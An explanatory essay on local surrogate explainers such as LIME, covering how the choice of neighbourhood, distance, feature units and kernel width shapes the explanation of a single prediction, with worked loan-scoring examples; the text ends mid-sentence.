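# Choosing the neighbourhood for a local explanation when neither the model nor its data can be seen

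## Explaining one prediction with a simple model fitted nearby

Many organisations make decisions with machine-learning models that are too complex for a person to read. A local surrogate is a simple model that explains one prediction of such a model. To build it, an explainer (a person or a program) sends altered versions of one case to the complex model, collects the outputs, and fits the surrogate to them, often as a linear formula with a few terms. The surrogate only has to match the complex model for cases close to the original.

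Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 a year, owes €10,000 and asks a bank for a loan. The bank sends these two figures to a scoring model run by another company, which returns an estimated probability of 0.40 that the applicant will repay. The bank lends only at 0.50 or above, so it refuses the loan. The bank's staff cannot inspect the model, and the other company does not share the data it used to train it. However, the staff can submit any other pair of figures and see the resulting score.

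The scoring model, written f, is a black box, a trained model whose outputs the explainer can query but whose inner workings the explainer does not use. The applicant's pair of figures, written x, is the instance, the single input whose prediction needs explaining. On a chart of income against debt, the decision boundary is the line where the score passes 0.50, which separates the applicants the bank refuses from those it accepts. A counterfactual is an input close to x but on the other side of that line. *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"* (Laugel, 2020), a doctoral thesis on explaining classifiers (models that sort inputs into classes), gives the example of a customer refused a loan who would have got the credit with $1,000 more in yearly salary and two fewer cigarettes a week.

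A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, whereas a local explanation covers one prediction. The two can disagree, since a feature that matters a lot across all credit applicants may make no difference to one of them. People also want different things from a local explanation. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) point out that a customer who is refused credit may want to know how their situation differs from that of similar customers who got it, while a regulator may check the same model for signs of discrimination.

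### The three steps

Laugel divides building any surrogate into three steps. In the first, the explainer draws new points and labels each with f. For the loan, this could mean a few thousand pairs of income and debt, each with its score from the black box. Because the labels are the model's scores rather than real borrowers' repayment records, the surrogate describes the model, whether or not the model is right about borrowers. The scores also need to vary. *bLIMEy* (2019), a paper on building surrogate explainers, notes that for tabular data, no meaningful local surrogate can be built if f puts all the points in one class with similar probability.

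In the second step, the explainer fits the surrogate, g, to the labelled points. The explainer may also weight each point so that an error close to x counts more than an error far away.

The third step is to read the explanation off g. If g is linear, the explanation is its coefficients, such as how much the score rises for each extra €1,000 of income and falls for each extra €1,000 of debt. If g is a decision tree, the explanation is the conditions that x satisfies on its path down the tree. LORE, a method by Guidotti and colleagues, uses a decision tree and also searches it for the fewest changes to x that would lead to the other class.

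The neighbourhood is the region or weighted set of points on which the explainer fits g, and local fidelity is how well the outputs of g match those of f inside it. A figure for local fidelity therefore means little without a stated neighbourhood. Poyiadzi and colleagues regard constructing the neighbourhood as the critical part of the procedure, because it controls where g imitates f and hence what the explanation means. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of variants of LIME, the best-known local surrogate, still divides the procedure into steps, grouping the variants by what they alter, such as the sampling, the surrogate or the weighting.

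### LIME's objective and its kernel

That best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with a general objective:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here G is the family of simple models the explainer chooses from, such as all linear formulas. The weighting πₓ depends on closeness to x, and the loss L measures how poorly g matches f under that weighting. The penalty Ω measures complexity, which may be the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear formula or the depth of a tree. The objective balances accuracy near x against keeping the explanation short enough to read.

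For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the loss and the weighting as follows:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the sampled points z, and z′ is the same point in a form a person can read, such as a list of the words still present in a text. The bracket holds the surrogate's error at that point, which is squared so that positive and negative errors don't cancel. D is a distance the explainer must choose; Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The second formula is the exponential kernel, and σ is its width. A point at x itself has weight 1, a point at distance σ has weight 0.37, and a point at distance 2σ has weight below 0.02. A larger σ gives distant points more weight, which can change the explanation considerably.

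Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty Ω to zero if g uses at most K features and to infinity otherwise. The user sets K. Because an exact search under this limit is intractable, they first pick K features with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then compute the coefficients by weighted least squares.

In an example from Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, a classifier gives the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam. The explainer deletes words at random and records each variant as a mask, a list of zeros and ones marking which of the seven words remain. Molnar prints five variants. The probability is 0.17 in the three that lack "channel!" and 0.99 in the two that keep it. With K = 1, a surrogate that starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 when "channel!" is present matches all five exactly.

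### A fit by hand

Such a perfect match is unusual, and when it occurs the weights don't affect the fit. The loan is a more typical example. Suppose the explainer holds the debt at €10,000, computes f's score at five incomes, and measures distance in steps of €2,000. A kernel width of 1.2 steps makes the weights very nearly 1, 1/2 and 1/16.

| Income | Steps from x | Score from f | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
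| €26,000 | −2 | 0.30 | 1/16 |
| €28,000 | −1 | 0.30 | 1/2 |
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| €32,000 | +1 | 0.60 | 1/2 |
| €34,000 | +2 | 0.60 | 1/16 |

The surrogate is a straight line, g(u) = a + b·u, where u is the number of steps from x. Because the points lie symmetrically around x, weighted least squares reduces to two fractions. The slope b is the sum of weight × steps × score, divided by the sum of weight × steps²:

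b = [½ · (0.60 − 0.30) + 1/16 · 2 · (0.60 − 0.30)] / [½ · 2 + 1/16 · 8] = 0.1875 / 1.5 = 0.125

The level a is the weighted average of the five scores, 0.906 / 2.125, or about 0.43.

The explanation is the slope of the line. Close to this applicant, each extra €2,000 of income adds about 0.125 to the score. The line reaches 0.50 at an income of roughly €31,200. Of the five points, the nearest that the bank would accept is at €32,000, which makes it a counterfactual. The line stays within 0.05 of f at the three middle incomes. It is off by 0.12 at €26,000, but that point has a weight of 1/16, so the error has little effect on the fit. With equal weights, the slope would have been 0.09.

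If debt varies as well, g gains a second coefficient and the arithmetic gets longer, but the method is the same. In practice, a computer does the calculation over thousands of points. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes, because each sample requires one query to f.

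The explanation can be useful even when the model has high test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues took a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on texts it had not seen. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that if f is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They add that an explanation that can only switch patches of an image on and off cannot show why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

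### With neither the model nor its data

The objective leaves open where the sampled points should come from and how far they should spread. An explainer who has data can take both from the data. Laugel studies what happens to an explainer who has none, and calls this the fully agnostic context. It rests on two assumptions:

- The explainer knows nothing about the model beyond its answers to queries. It could be a neural network, a set of decision trees or anything else.
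- The explainer has no data, neither the training set nor any other, apart from the instance itself.

LIME assumes by design that the model cannot be seen, but a method can easily assume this without assuming the same of the model's data. Laugel sometimes also assumes that f returns only a class ("refused") and no score, in which case the hand calculation above would not work as given.

These restrictions are severe but common. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, who probably doesn't know what kind of model it contains or which patients its makers used to train it. Other models can be reached only through an online interface or a piece of software. A company may keep its model confidential, and privacy rules may prevent access to the training data.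 Assuming nothing about the model or its data also has a practical advantage, because the same explainer works with any model and doesn't have to change when the owner retrains or replaces the model.

Laugel draws three risks from the same assumptions. The first is that the explanation rests on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the real data. In one test, Laugel trained a classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s and then searched for counterfactuals without using the data. The search returned copies of the original images with altered pixels scattered across the whole picture. The results were not proper digits, but they changed the classifier's output, so they accurately show how f behaves. A person still learns little from them about what separates an 8 from a 9.

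Another risk is that an explanation may be unjustified. Laugel calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. Some models, especially those that overfit, have small isolated pockets of one class that contain no training examples. Someone who can only query the model cannot tell such a pocket from any other region. Laugel ran three counterfactual methods on instances with a high risk of such pockets nearby and checked the results against the training data. On a dataset of online news articles, 77% of the counterfactuals from a version of LORE were justified, against 46% for a hill-climbing method and 30% for Growing Spheres, Laugel's own method, which looks for the closest counterfactual. Because the instances were chosen for their high risk, these shares do not describe an average prediction.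 They do suggest that staying as close as possible to x does not prevent unjustified counterfactuals and may make them more common.

The remaining risk is that the explanation is not local enough, meaning that g describes a part of the decision boundary other than the one that matters for x. Laugel traces this problem in LIME to its sampling step.

### What LIME's tabular version takes from data

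LIME's versions for text and images come close to the fully agnostic setting because they make their samples from the instance itself, by deleting words or greying out patches. A table row has no parts that can be removed in this way. An income of €30,000 has to be replaced with another income, and the explainer needs information about which incomes to try.

The usual tabular version takes the answer from a dataset. According to the documentation of the LIME software package, the user hands over a table of training data. The program perturbs numerical features with the means and standard deviations of that table, and draws categories as often as they occur in it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure in detail. For the loan it would run like this:

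1. The program cuts the incomes in the dataset into four bins with equal numbers of people in each, and does the same for the debts.
2. For every new point it picks an income bin and a debt bin at random. Inside each bin it draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and spread of the data in that bin.
3. It records, for each feature, a 1 if the new point falls in the same bin as the applicant and a 0 if it does not. The surrogate uses only these zeros and ones.
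4. It weights each point by exp(−m / 2σ²), where m is the number of features whose bin differs from the applicant's.

The kernel here has the same shape as in the 2016 formula, apart from a factor of two, but its distance depends on how many features fall in a different bin from the applicant's. Someone who earns €100 more than the applicant counts as different if a bin edge lies between them, while a gap of several thousand euros is ignored if both incomes fall in the same bin. The default width in the documentation is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 1.06 for two features. At that width, a person in a different bin on both income and debt still has a weight of 0.41.

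The data thus determine where the points fall, what counts as close and, by default, where the sampling is centred. According to the LIME documentation, points are drawn from a bell curve centred on the mean of the data unless the user asks for it to be centred on the instance. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe LIME as drawing points from a bell curve around the instance, which is the optional setting. Garreau and von Luxburg observe that in the binned procedure, any two applicants who share all their bins get the same sampling scheme.

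The dataset need not be the one that trained f, and the program can run without a dataset if the user enters the bin edges, means and spreads directly. This helps someone who has summary figures but is not allowed to see individual records. An explainer in the fully agnostic setting has no summary figures either, and would have to invent four income bands, with a typical income and a spread for each, knowing only a single applicant.

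## Why the instance and the model's answers do not determine a neighbourhood

An explainer who knows one applicant and can query the scoring model has to decide which other applicants count as close. More queries may look like the way to settle this. The argument that they cannot settle it runs as follows:

1. A local surrogate needs a neighbourhood, and a neighbourhood needs a distance, a size, a centre and a distribution of points.
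2. For most models, different choices of these four parts give different surrogates.
3. The instance and the model's answers supply none of the four.
4. Any choice therefore brings in something from outside, such as data, knowledge of the subject, a purpose or a software default.

Some neighbourhoods can still be better than others, but the reason for preferring one has to come from something other than x and f. Teaching texts on LIME tend to state this without much argument. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, write that it is not clear in advance how to specify a neighbourhood properly. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, calls the definition arbitrary when there is no prior information, but notes that heuristics exist.

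### What a neighbourhood consists of

The four parts overlap, so the list could be shorter. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe a neighbourhood with a probability distribution over random changes and an operation, such as addition or multiplication, that combines each change with x. If most of the changes are small, the distribution implies a centre and a size, and the explainer needs no separate distance. An explainer who samples evenly from a ball needs a distance and a radius but no kernel. Either way, the surrogate is fitted to a weighted set of points that someone has to choose. In the same framework, the user also chooses the family of simple models and the loss.

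Existing methods fill in these parts very differently. Poyiadzi and colleagues plotted the neighbourhoods that several methods produced for the same instance and the same neural network, which was trained on points that form two interlocking crescents. The sampled points covered quite different regions. GSLS, a method by Laugel and colleagues, samples evenly from a ball around the nearest point of the other class. PALEX keeps some of the instance's values and replaces the rest with values from a dataset. KernelSHAP holds some features at the instance's values, lets the others vary over background data, and divides the prediction among the features. PALEX and KernelSHAP need data, so they cannot be used in the fully agnostic setting.

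### How much the choice matters

The choice of neighbourhood hardly matters if f is linear in the features, because any neighbourhood whose points vary in every direction gives back the same linear formula. Han and colleagues state the more general result that the surrogate recovers f exactly when f belongs to the family G of simple models and the sampled points span the whole input space.

For all other models they prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let ℓ(f, g, z) be the error of a surrogate g at an input z, and define

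d(f, G) = the minimum over g in G of the maximum over z of ℓ(f, g, z)

The quantity d(f, G) is the largest error that even the best simple model in G makes somewhere. If a surrogate g\* has an error below some small ε throughout one neighbourhood of x, the theorem guarantees that x has another neighbourhood in which the largest error of g\* is at least d(f, G). The theorem requires only that f and g take the same inputs and that the loss over a neighbourhood is zero exactly when f and g agree on it. The proof makes no assumption about the form of G or about the first neighbourhood.

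The proof uses the definition of d(f, G), by which every member of G, including g\*, has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input. The second neighbourhood only has to include an input where g\* has such an error. For example, the line calculated by hand for the loan applicant gives a repayment probability of 2.3 at an income of €60,000, fifteen steps from the applicant. No probability exceeds 1, so the line's largest error is at least 1.3 in any neighbourhood that reaches this far.

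The theorem establishes little about points near x, because the second neighbourhood may have to extend too far from x to count as local. It rules out a surrogate that is best everywhere, but leaves open whether two sensible neighbourhoods close to x will disagree. When f belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem is trivial.

In an experiment closer to practice, Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of countries and explained its predictions for 100 test points with seven methods. They scored each method by changing the features it ranked least important and measuring how far the prediction moved, which should be little if the ranking is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and three similar methods did best. When they added random noise instead, two methods based on the model's gradient (its rate of change in each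 feature) did best. They found the same pattern on a dataset of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. An explainer thus cannot find the right neighbourhood by testing methods against each other, because choosing how the test changes features already means choosing a neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues propose narrowing the choice to methods that return the model f itself whenever f is simple enough. For continuous data, this excludes LIME's binary perturbations. They say the choice among the remaining methods depends on which neighbourhood suits the context.

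Changing only the distance measure can also reorder an explanation. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023), in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, trained a random forest on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and explained its predictions with LIME. They compared Euclidean distance with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature. With LIME's default width, switching between the two moved a feature by an average of 8.69 places in the importance ranking. The average would be about 10 places for two random rankings of 30 features, so the two explanations' rankings agreed only slightly more than random ones would.

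Most of that effect comes from a change in the neighbourhood's size. LIME's default compares lists of zeros and ones, for which the Manhattan distance is the square of the Euclidean distance. By the paper's kernel formula, a sampled point that differs from x on 15 of the 30 features has a weight of 0.41 under the Euclidean distance and about two millionths under the Manhattan distance. The Manhattan neighbourhood is therefore nearly empty, and an index of agreement between repeated runs on the same instance fell from 99.39 to 9.48 out of 100. When Barrera-Vicent and colleagues widened the kernel to match the new distance, the index returned to 99.35 and the average shift dropped to 0.19 places.

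Kopper regards the distance as the least arbitrary choice in LIME, and for lists of zeros and ones this experiment supports that view. The view applies less well to raw features. *FOCUS* (2019), which searches for counterfactuals of tree-based models, produces different types of counterfactual depending on the distance. Manhattan distance, for example, favours changes to few features. With mixed data, the distance must also set how much a change of job category, for example, counts relative to a change of income. One formula that Kopper describes multiplies every change of category by a constant λ. Its inventor recommends setting λ to the average standard deviation of the numerical features, which an explainer cannot compute without data.

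### One model in two units

A small example shows why the numbers in x do not determine the distance. Let feature 1 be an applicant's extra savings in thousands of euros, and feature 2 their extra time with their current employer in quarters of a year, both measured from today. The instance is then x = (0, 0). Suppose the model accepts the applicant (f = 1) if feature 1 is at least 1 or feature 2 is at least 2, and rejects them (f = 0) otherwise.

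The class changes at a distance of 1 along feature 1 (savings, in thousands of euros) and at a distance of 2 along feature 2 (employment, in quarters). The nearest change of class is therefore €1,000 of extra savings. If employment is recorded in years instead, the second distance becomes 0.5 and the nearest change of class is half a year of extra employment, although the model accepts and refuses exactly the same people as before.

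The surrogate changes with the unit. Suppose the explainer samples evenly from a circle around x and makes its radius one and a half times the distance to the nearest change of class, so that the size adapts to the model. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares then has these slopes:

| Unit of feature 2 | Radius | Slope for savings | Slope for employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0 |
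| Years | 0.75 | 0 | 0.47 |

When employment is measured in quarters, the accepted applicants inside the circle are accepted only because of their savings, whereas in years they are accepted only because of their time in the job. Converting the slopes to a common unit does not remove this difference, since a slope of zero is zero in any unit. Both surrogates describe the same model correctly, but on regions of different shape. The circle drawn in years becomes an ellipse when employment is converted to quarters, reaching 0.75 along savings and 3 along employment.

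Even with only one feature, a nonlinear change of scale can alter which change of class is nearest. Analysts often replace income with its logarithm, so that equal distances represent equal percentage changes. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €30,000, but accepts people who earn below €18,000 under a subsidised scheme and people who earn above €45,000 on commercial terms. In euros, the lower threshold is €12,000 away and the upper one €15,000, so the nearest change of class is below the applicant's income. In natural logarithms, the lower threshold is 0.51 away and the upper one 0.41, so the nearest change is above it.

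Whether the exception for linear models applies to f also depends on whether income is expressed in euros or on a logarithmic scale. If the score rises by the same amount with every doubling of income, it is a straight line in log income and a curve in euros. Every neighbourhood then gives the same surrogate on the logarithmic scale, but in euros the surrogate's slope depends on the neighbourhood.

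An explainer could use the units in which the model's interface takes x, such as euros for income and quarters for employment. But whoever designed the interface chose those units, probably with no explanation in mind.

### What queries can supply

The model's answers provide one measure of closeness that does not depend on the features' units, the difference |f(x) − f(z)| between two scores, but it defines a poor neighbourhood. An applicant with ten times the income and a very large debt would be at distance zero from x if the model scored both at 0.40. Restricting the sample to points with scores close to f(x) also removes the variation the surrogate is supposed to explain. If the model returns only a class, this distance has just two values.

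Queries can also locate the decision boundary, which might then set the size of the neighbourhood, but the search needs a distance before it can start. Laugel acknowledges that the explainer knows nothing about any distance the classifier may use, possibly one defined in another feature space, and adopts the Euclidean distance as a reasonable assumption. Laugel faces a similar difficulty in measuring local fidelity inside a ball around x. The ball should at least reach the decision boundary, but the distance to the boundary cannot be observed, and repeated sampling only approximates it. In the experiments, Laugel sets the radius as a percentage of the largest distance between x and the points of the dataset, but a fully agnostic explainer does not have the dataset.

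The argument is weakest for the centre of the neighbourhood, since x itself is an obvious candidate. But the instance gives no reason to centre the neighbourhood on it, and some methods don't. GSLS deliberately moves the centre to the decision boundary, and the LIME package by default samples around the mean of the data.

Text gives the explainer a little more to work with, because it consists of words that can be deleted. LIME represents each altered text as a mask, with a one for every word kept and a zero for every word deleted, and measures the cosine distance between that mask and a list of ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that the resulting weight depends only on how many words are missing. This avoids the problem of units, but it still assumes that every word counts equally towards closeness, so deleting "not" moves a sentence as far as deleting "the".

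### Shrinking the neighbourhood to a point

The strongest objection to the argument concerns smooth models. If f is differentiable at x, then for a small change h

f(x + h) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · h + a remainder that shrinks faster than h

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score rises per unit of each feature. Close enough to x, f is almost linear, so the slopes of a linear surrogate fitted to ever smaller neighbourhoods approach the gradient, provided the points keep spreading in all directions. The choice of distance does not affect this limit, because Euclidean distance, Manhattan distance and any version with rescaled features differ by at most a fixed factor, so a neighbourhood that shrinks to a point under one does so under all. The choice of units does not affect the surrogate's predictions either. A slope per year is four times the slope per quarter, but both predict the same effect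 for six more months in the job.

Han and colleagues prove a related limit for a g fitted so that its slopes match the gradients of f at noisy copies of x. This fit yields the average of those gradients, which tends to the gradient at x as the noise shrinks. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the first theoretical analysis of LIME, left the extension to general functions to future work and proposed using the same kind of expansion for it.

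The objection is partly right, because for a smooth model that returns a score, x and f alone determine one local linear formula. But this formula is of limited use to an explainer, for four reasons.

- **Many models are not smooth.** A decision tree gives the same output throughout each of its regions, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges between regions, where it does not exist. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many such trees, share this property, as does any model that returns only a class. In the savings example the gradient at x is (0, 0), although €1,000 would change the decision.
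- **The order of the features still depends on units.** Suppose the score rises by 0.06 per extra €1,000 of income and by 0.03 per extra quarter in the job. Income comes first. Per year, employment has a slope of 0.12 and comes first instead. An explanation that names only the most important features needs such an order.
- **A gradient covers no region of positive size.** It is a rate of change at x. An applicant wants to know what an extra €1,000 would do, and the gradient answers that only if f stays nearly linear over the whole €1,000. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that common local explanations are uninformative when one assumes little or nothing about the model.
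- **Queries only approximate the gradient.** The explainer has to compare scores a finite step apart. If the interface rounds scores to two decimals and the slope is 0.06 per €1,000, a step of €10 changes the score by 0.0006, which will usually not show. The explainer must choose a larger step, which again means choosing a size.

Gradient × Input, another method that Han and colleagues analyse, partly remedies the dependence on units. It multiplies each slope by the instance's own value. A larger unit raises the slope and lowers the value by the same factor, so the order of features no longer depends on the unit, but it now depends on where each scale has its zero. A feature with the value 0 always gets an importance of 0. In the savings example, this happens to both features because they are measured from the applicant's present position.

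Narrowing LIME's kernel does not reliably bring its coefficients closer to the gradient either. *s-LIME* (2022) explained one instance from a wine dataset at several kernel widths, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero.

### Standardising the features

A practitioner would probably object instead that nobody should compute distances on raw units. The standard remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. If employment is measured in years instead of quarters, its values and its standard deviation both shrink by a factor of four, so the scaled distances stay the same. Kopper advises always scaling the features in LIME, because otherwise those with the largest numbers dominate the distance. Molnar's chapter *LIME* notes that LIME's tabular version computes its kernel on normalised data.

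Measuring distance in standard deviations solves the problem of units, but a standard deviation comes from data, and the choice of data matters. Suppose time in the job has a standard deviation of 4 quarters among both students and homeowners, while savings have a standard deviation of €500 among students and €4,000 among homeowners. Using the students' data, the €1,000 gap in savings is 2 standard deviations and the two-quarter gap in employment is half of one, so employment is the nearer route to acceptance. Using the homeowners' data, the savings gap is only a quarter of a standard deviation, so savings become the nearer route. An explainer would have to decide which group the applicant belongs with, and a person can easily belong to both.

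Standardising does not undo a logarithm, because incomes and log incomes have distributions with different shapes as well as different spreads. Taking logarithms does not change which people fall below a given quantile. If 40% of people earn less than a given income, the same 40% have a lower log income, so LIME's default bins group people the same way on either scale. However, finding the quartiles takes more data than finding a standard deviation. Neither method answers the question Molnar raises in *LIME*, whether one unit of distance in one feature is worth one unit in another. Standardising treats a typical difference in savings and a typical difference in employment as equally large, which is a convention.

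Outside information can also be general knowledge, such as knowledge of human vision, instead of a dataset. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) replaces LIME's cosine distance for images with MS-SSIM, a measure designed to reflect how similar two pictures look to a person, on the grounds that people will look at the explanation. Someone who has never seen the model's training images can still compute MS-SSIM. People have no such shared sense of similarity for savings and employment.

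### A controlled test of recoding

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tests how much the way a feature is recorded matters in practice. It examines one form of recoding on UCI Adult, a set of US census records from 1994. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and kept the forest fixed. Before each query, Patel replaced the person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using 3, 5 or 10 bands of either equal width or equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, for example, every age under about 41 became 29.

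Patel used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain the predictions for the same 120 people under every condition. Both methods sample randomly, so Patel also reran each one on the original ages with different random seeds and used the changes between these reruns as a baseline for judging the effect of the bands.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which the importance of age moved more than between reruns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
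| Typical change, as a multiple of the change between reruns | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |

Only the coarsest setting, with three bands, moved LIME's figure for age beyond the baseline. The order of the features barely changed for either method. The median rank correlation between the explanations before and after was at least 0.979, and the three most important features typically stayed the same. At most 5.8% of people moved to the other predicted class. Yet for KernelSHAP, between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, kept the same predicted class but had a clearly different figure for age.

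These results are reassuring for someone who reads only the top three features, but less so for someone who wants to know whether age mattered a lot or a little. Patel also warns that the design cannot separate a change of representation from a change of input. When the model receives a 20-year-old as a 29-year-old, its input has changed. For KernelSHAP, the banded condition is mathematically identical to explaining the original model at the altered age, with altered background data. In the savings example, by contrast, the model receives the same applicant whether the record uses quarters or years.

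The width of the neighbourhood may explain the small effect on LIME. A line fitted across several age bands averages over the steps between them, so the steps may have little effect on its slope. Patel suggests testing this by narrowing the kernel until it is smaller than a band. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one forest, and both methods had training data. LIME's coefficients were slopes per standard deviation of that data, which removes any effect of the unit of measurement, but an explainer without data cannot scale its coefficients this way.

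### Whether a purpose would settle it

If the missing information has to come from outside the instance and the model's answers, the reason for wanting an explanation is a natural source. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that researchers have worked backwards, proposing methods before defining the problem they should solve. They add that nobody can trace the output of existing methods to a particular need, because the methods' objectives are not clearly defined. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with default settings on the same prediction for one person in the Adult dataset and got conflicting explanations. This single case cannot show how common such conflicts are, and the two methods report different quantities. It does illustrate the problem for a practitioner who has both results but no stated purpose by which to choose between them.

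The purpose of an explanation can do much to determine the neighbourhood. If the refused applicant wants to know the quickest way to be accepted, savings and employment can both be measured in time. An applicant who can save €250 a month needs four months to reach €1,000 and six months to gain two more quarters in the job, so savings are the nearer route. For an applicant who can save only €100 a month, the savings take ten months, so employment is nearer. The exchange rate between the features depends on how much the applicant can save each month, which appears in neither x nor f, and not on whether the record uses quarters or years.

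The regulator, checking whether a model treats people differently because of their age, would instead vary age and hold income and debt fixed. This purpose determines the direction in which to vary the instance, and the applicant's measure of distance, months of effort, is irrelevant to it. But the purpose does not determine how far to vary age. It also leaves open whether income should stay fixed, since a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same income are unusual in different ways.

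Han and colleagues describe an explanation as a simplification that is accurate enough to predict the outcomes of a set of changes to the input. A user who can list those changes and say how much each one matters has defined a neighbourhood. If the user also chooses the family of simple models and the loss, these choices together determine the best surrogate. Few users could write such a list. The applicant who wants the quickest route to a loan has given the explainer a way to measure distance and a reason to look as far as the nearest acceptance, but has not said how much weight a point three months away should have compared with one six months away.

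## How the width of the weighting changes the explanation

The kernel width σ sets how much a point three months away counts compared with one six months away. Changing σ can change whether a feature appears to raise or lower the model's output in the explanation.

### A slope that changes sign

Take a model with a single feature z, measured in standard deviations from its average, and let f(z) = z³ − z. The instance is x = 0. The output falls between z = −0.58 and z = 0.58 and rises everywhere else. The explainer draws points from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), gives each point the weight exp(−z²/σ²) and fits a straight line. With a very large number of points, the slope follows in four steps:

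1. The density of the points is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Multiplied by the weight, it becomes exp(−z²/2 − z²/σ²), which is another bell curve around 0. Its variance is s² = σ²/(σ² + 2).
2. Because this curve is symmetric around 0, the least-squares slope is the average of z · f(z) divided by the average of z².
3. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s², the average of z² is s² and the average of z⁴ is 3s⁴. The slope is therefore (3s⁴ − s²)/s² = 3s² − 1.
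4. Inserting s² gives a slope of (2σ² − 2)/(σ² + 2).

The table adds the weighted R², the share of the variation in f that the line accounts for under each weighting.

| Kernel width σ | Slope | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| No weighting | 2 | 0.40 |

According to the explanation, raising z lowers the output at σ = 0.75, has no effect at σ = 1, and raises the output at σ = 2. The model and the instance are the same in all three cases, and each line is the best fit for its own weighting. The line's slope is the weighted average of the gradient of f, 3z² − 1, and a wider kernel gives more weight to points where f rises. Which slope is useful depends on how large a change the user has in mind, since raising z by 0.1 lowers the output by about 0.1, while raising it by 2 increases the output by 6.

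The usual checks would not alert a user to the reversal. All five lines pass exactly through f(0) = 0, so each surrogate matches the prediction at x. The fits at σ = 0.75 and σ = 2 have about the same R², although their slopes have opposite signs.

Changing the kernel width can also reverse the sign of an effect when the model is a trained one. Molnar's chapter *LIME* explains a prediction at x = 1.6 with three kernel widths and gets a negative effect with one, a positive effect with another and no effect with the third. Kopper trained a random forest on simulated data with a wave-shaped pattern. For one point, the slope of the local explanation was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and averaged +0.64 at a width of 2.

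According to the formula, a larger σ makes the weighting less selective. A point one standard deviation from x has a weight of 0.17 at σ = 0.75 and 0.78 at σ = 2, and all weights approach 1 as σ grows further. Laugel's thesis says instead that a larger σ makes the weighting more selective, which contradicts the formula.

### The default width

Most users never choose a width, because the software supplies a default. The documentation gives it as 0.75 · √d for d features, and the code uses the same formula, both in *lime tabular*, a copy of LIME's program for tables, and in the version for the programming language R. Published papers give other formulas. Garreau and von Luxburg write √(0.75d) in one 2020 paper and 0.75d in another, *Explaining the Explainer*, while Kopper gives √d for the R version. With 30 features, the default is 4.1, whereas these three formulas would give 4.7, 22.5 and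 5.5.

The program's kernel and the 2016 formula differ by a factor of two in the exponent, so the same width gives different weights in each. The program gives a point at distance D the weight exp(−D²/2w²), where w is the width, so a width of w in the program equals σ = √2 · w in the 2016 formula. All widths below follow the program's definition, which Garreau and von Luxburg also use.

The difference changes the sign of the slope in the cubic example, which corresponds to running LIME on one feature with binning turned off. The default is then w = 0.75, or σ = 1.06, which gives a slope of +0.08. Putting 0.75 into the original formula would give −0.34.

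The factor √d is justified because it keeps the average weight from shrinking towards zero as the number of features grows. Suppose that x lies at the average of every feature and that the sampled points come from a standard normal distribution. The average weight of a point is then (w²/(1 + w²)) to the power d/2. At a fixed width of 0.5, this is 0.45 for one feature but only 0.0003 for ten, so 5,000 sampled points have the same total weight as 1.6 points at x. With the default width, which grows with √d, the average weight stays between 0.41 and 0.60 for any number of features.

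The factor 0.75 is harder to justify. Barrera-Vicent and colleagues interpret the default as 75% of the largest possible Euclidean distance between two lists of d zeros and ones. This explains what the number measures, but not why it should be 75% instead of 30%. Molnar also asks where the 0.75 comes from and finds no answer. Other programs have settled on different numbers:

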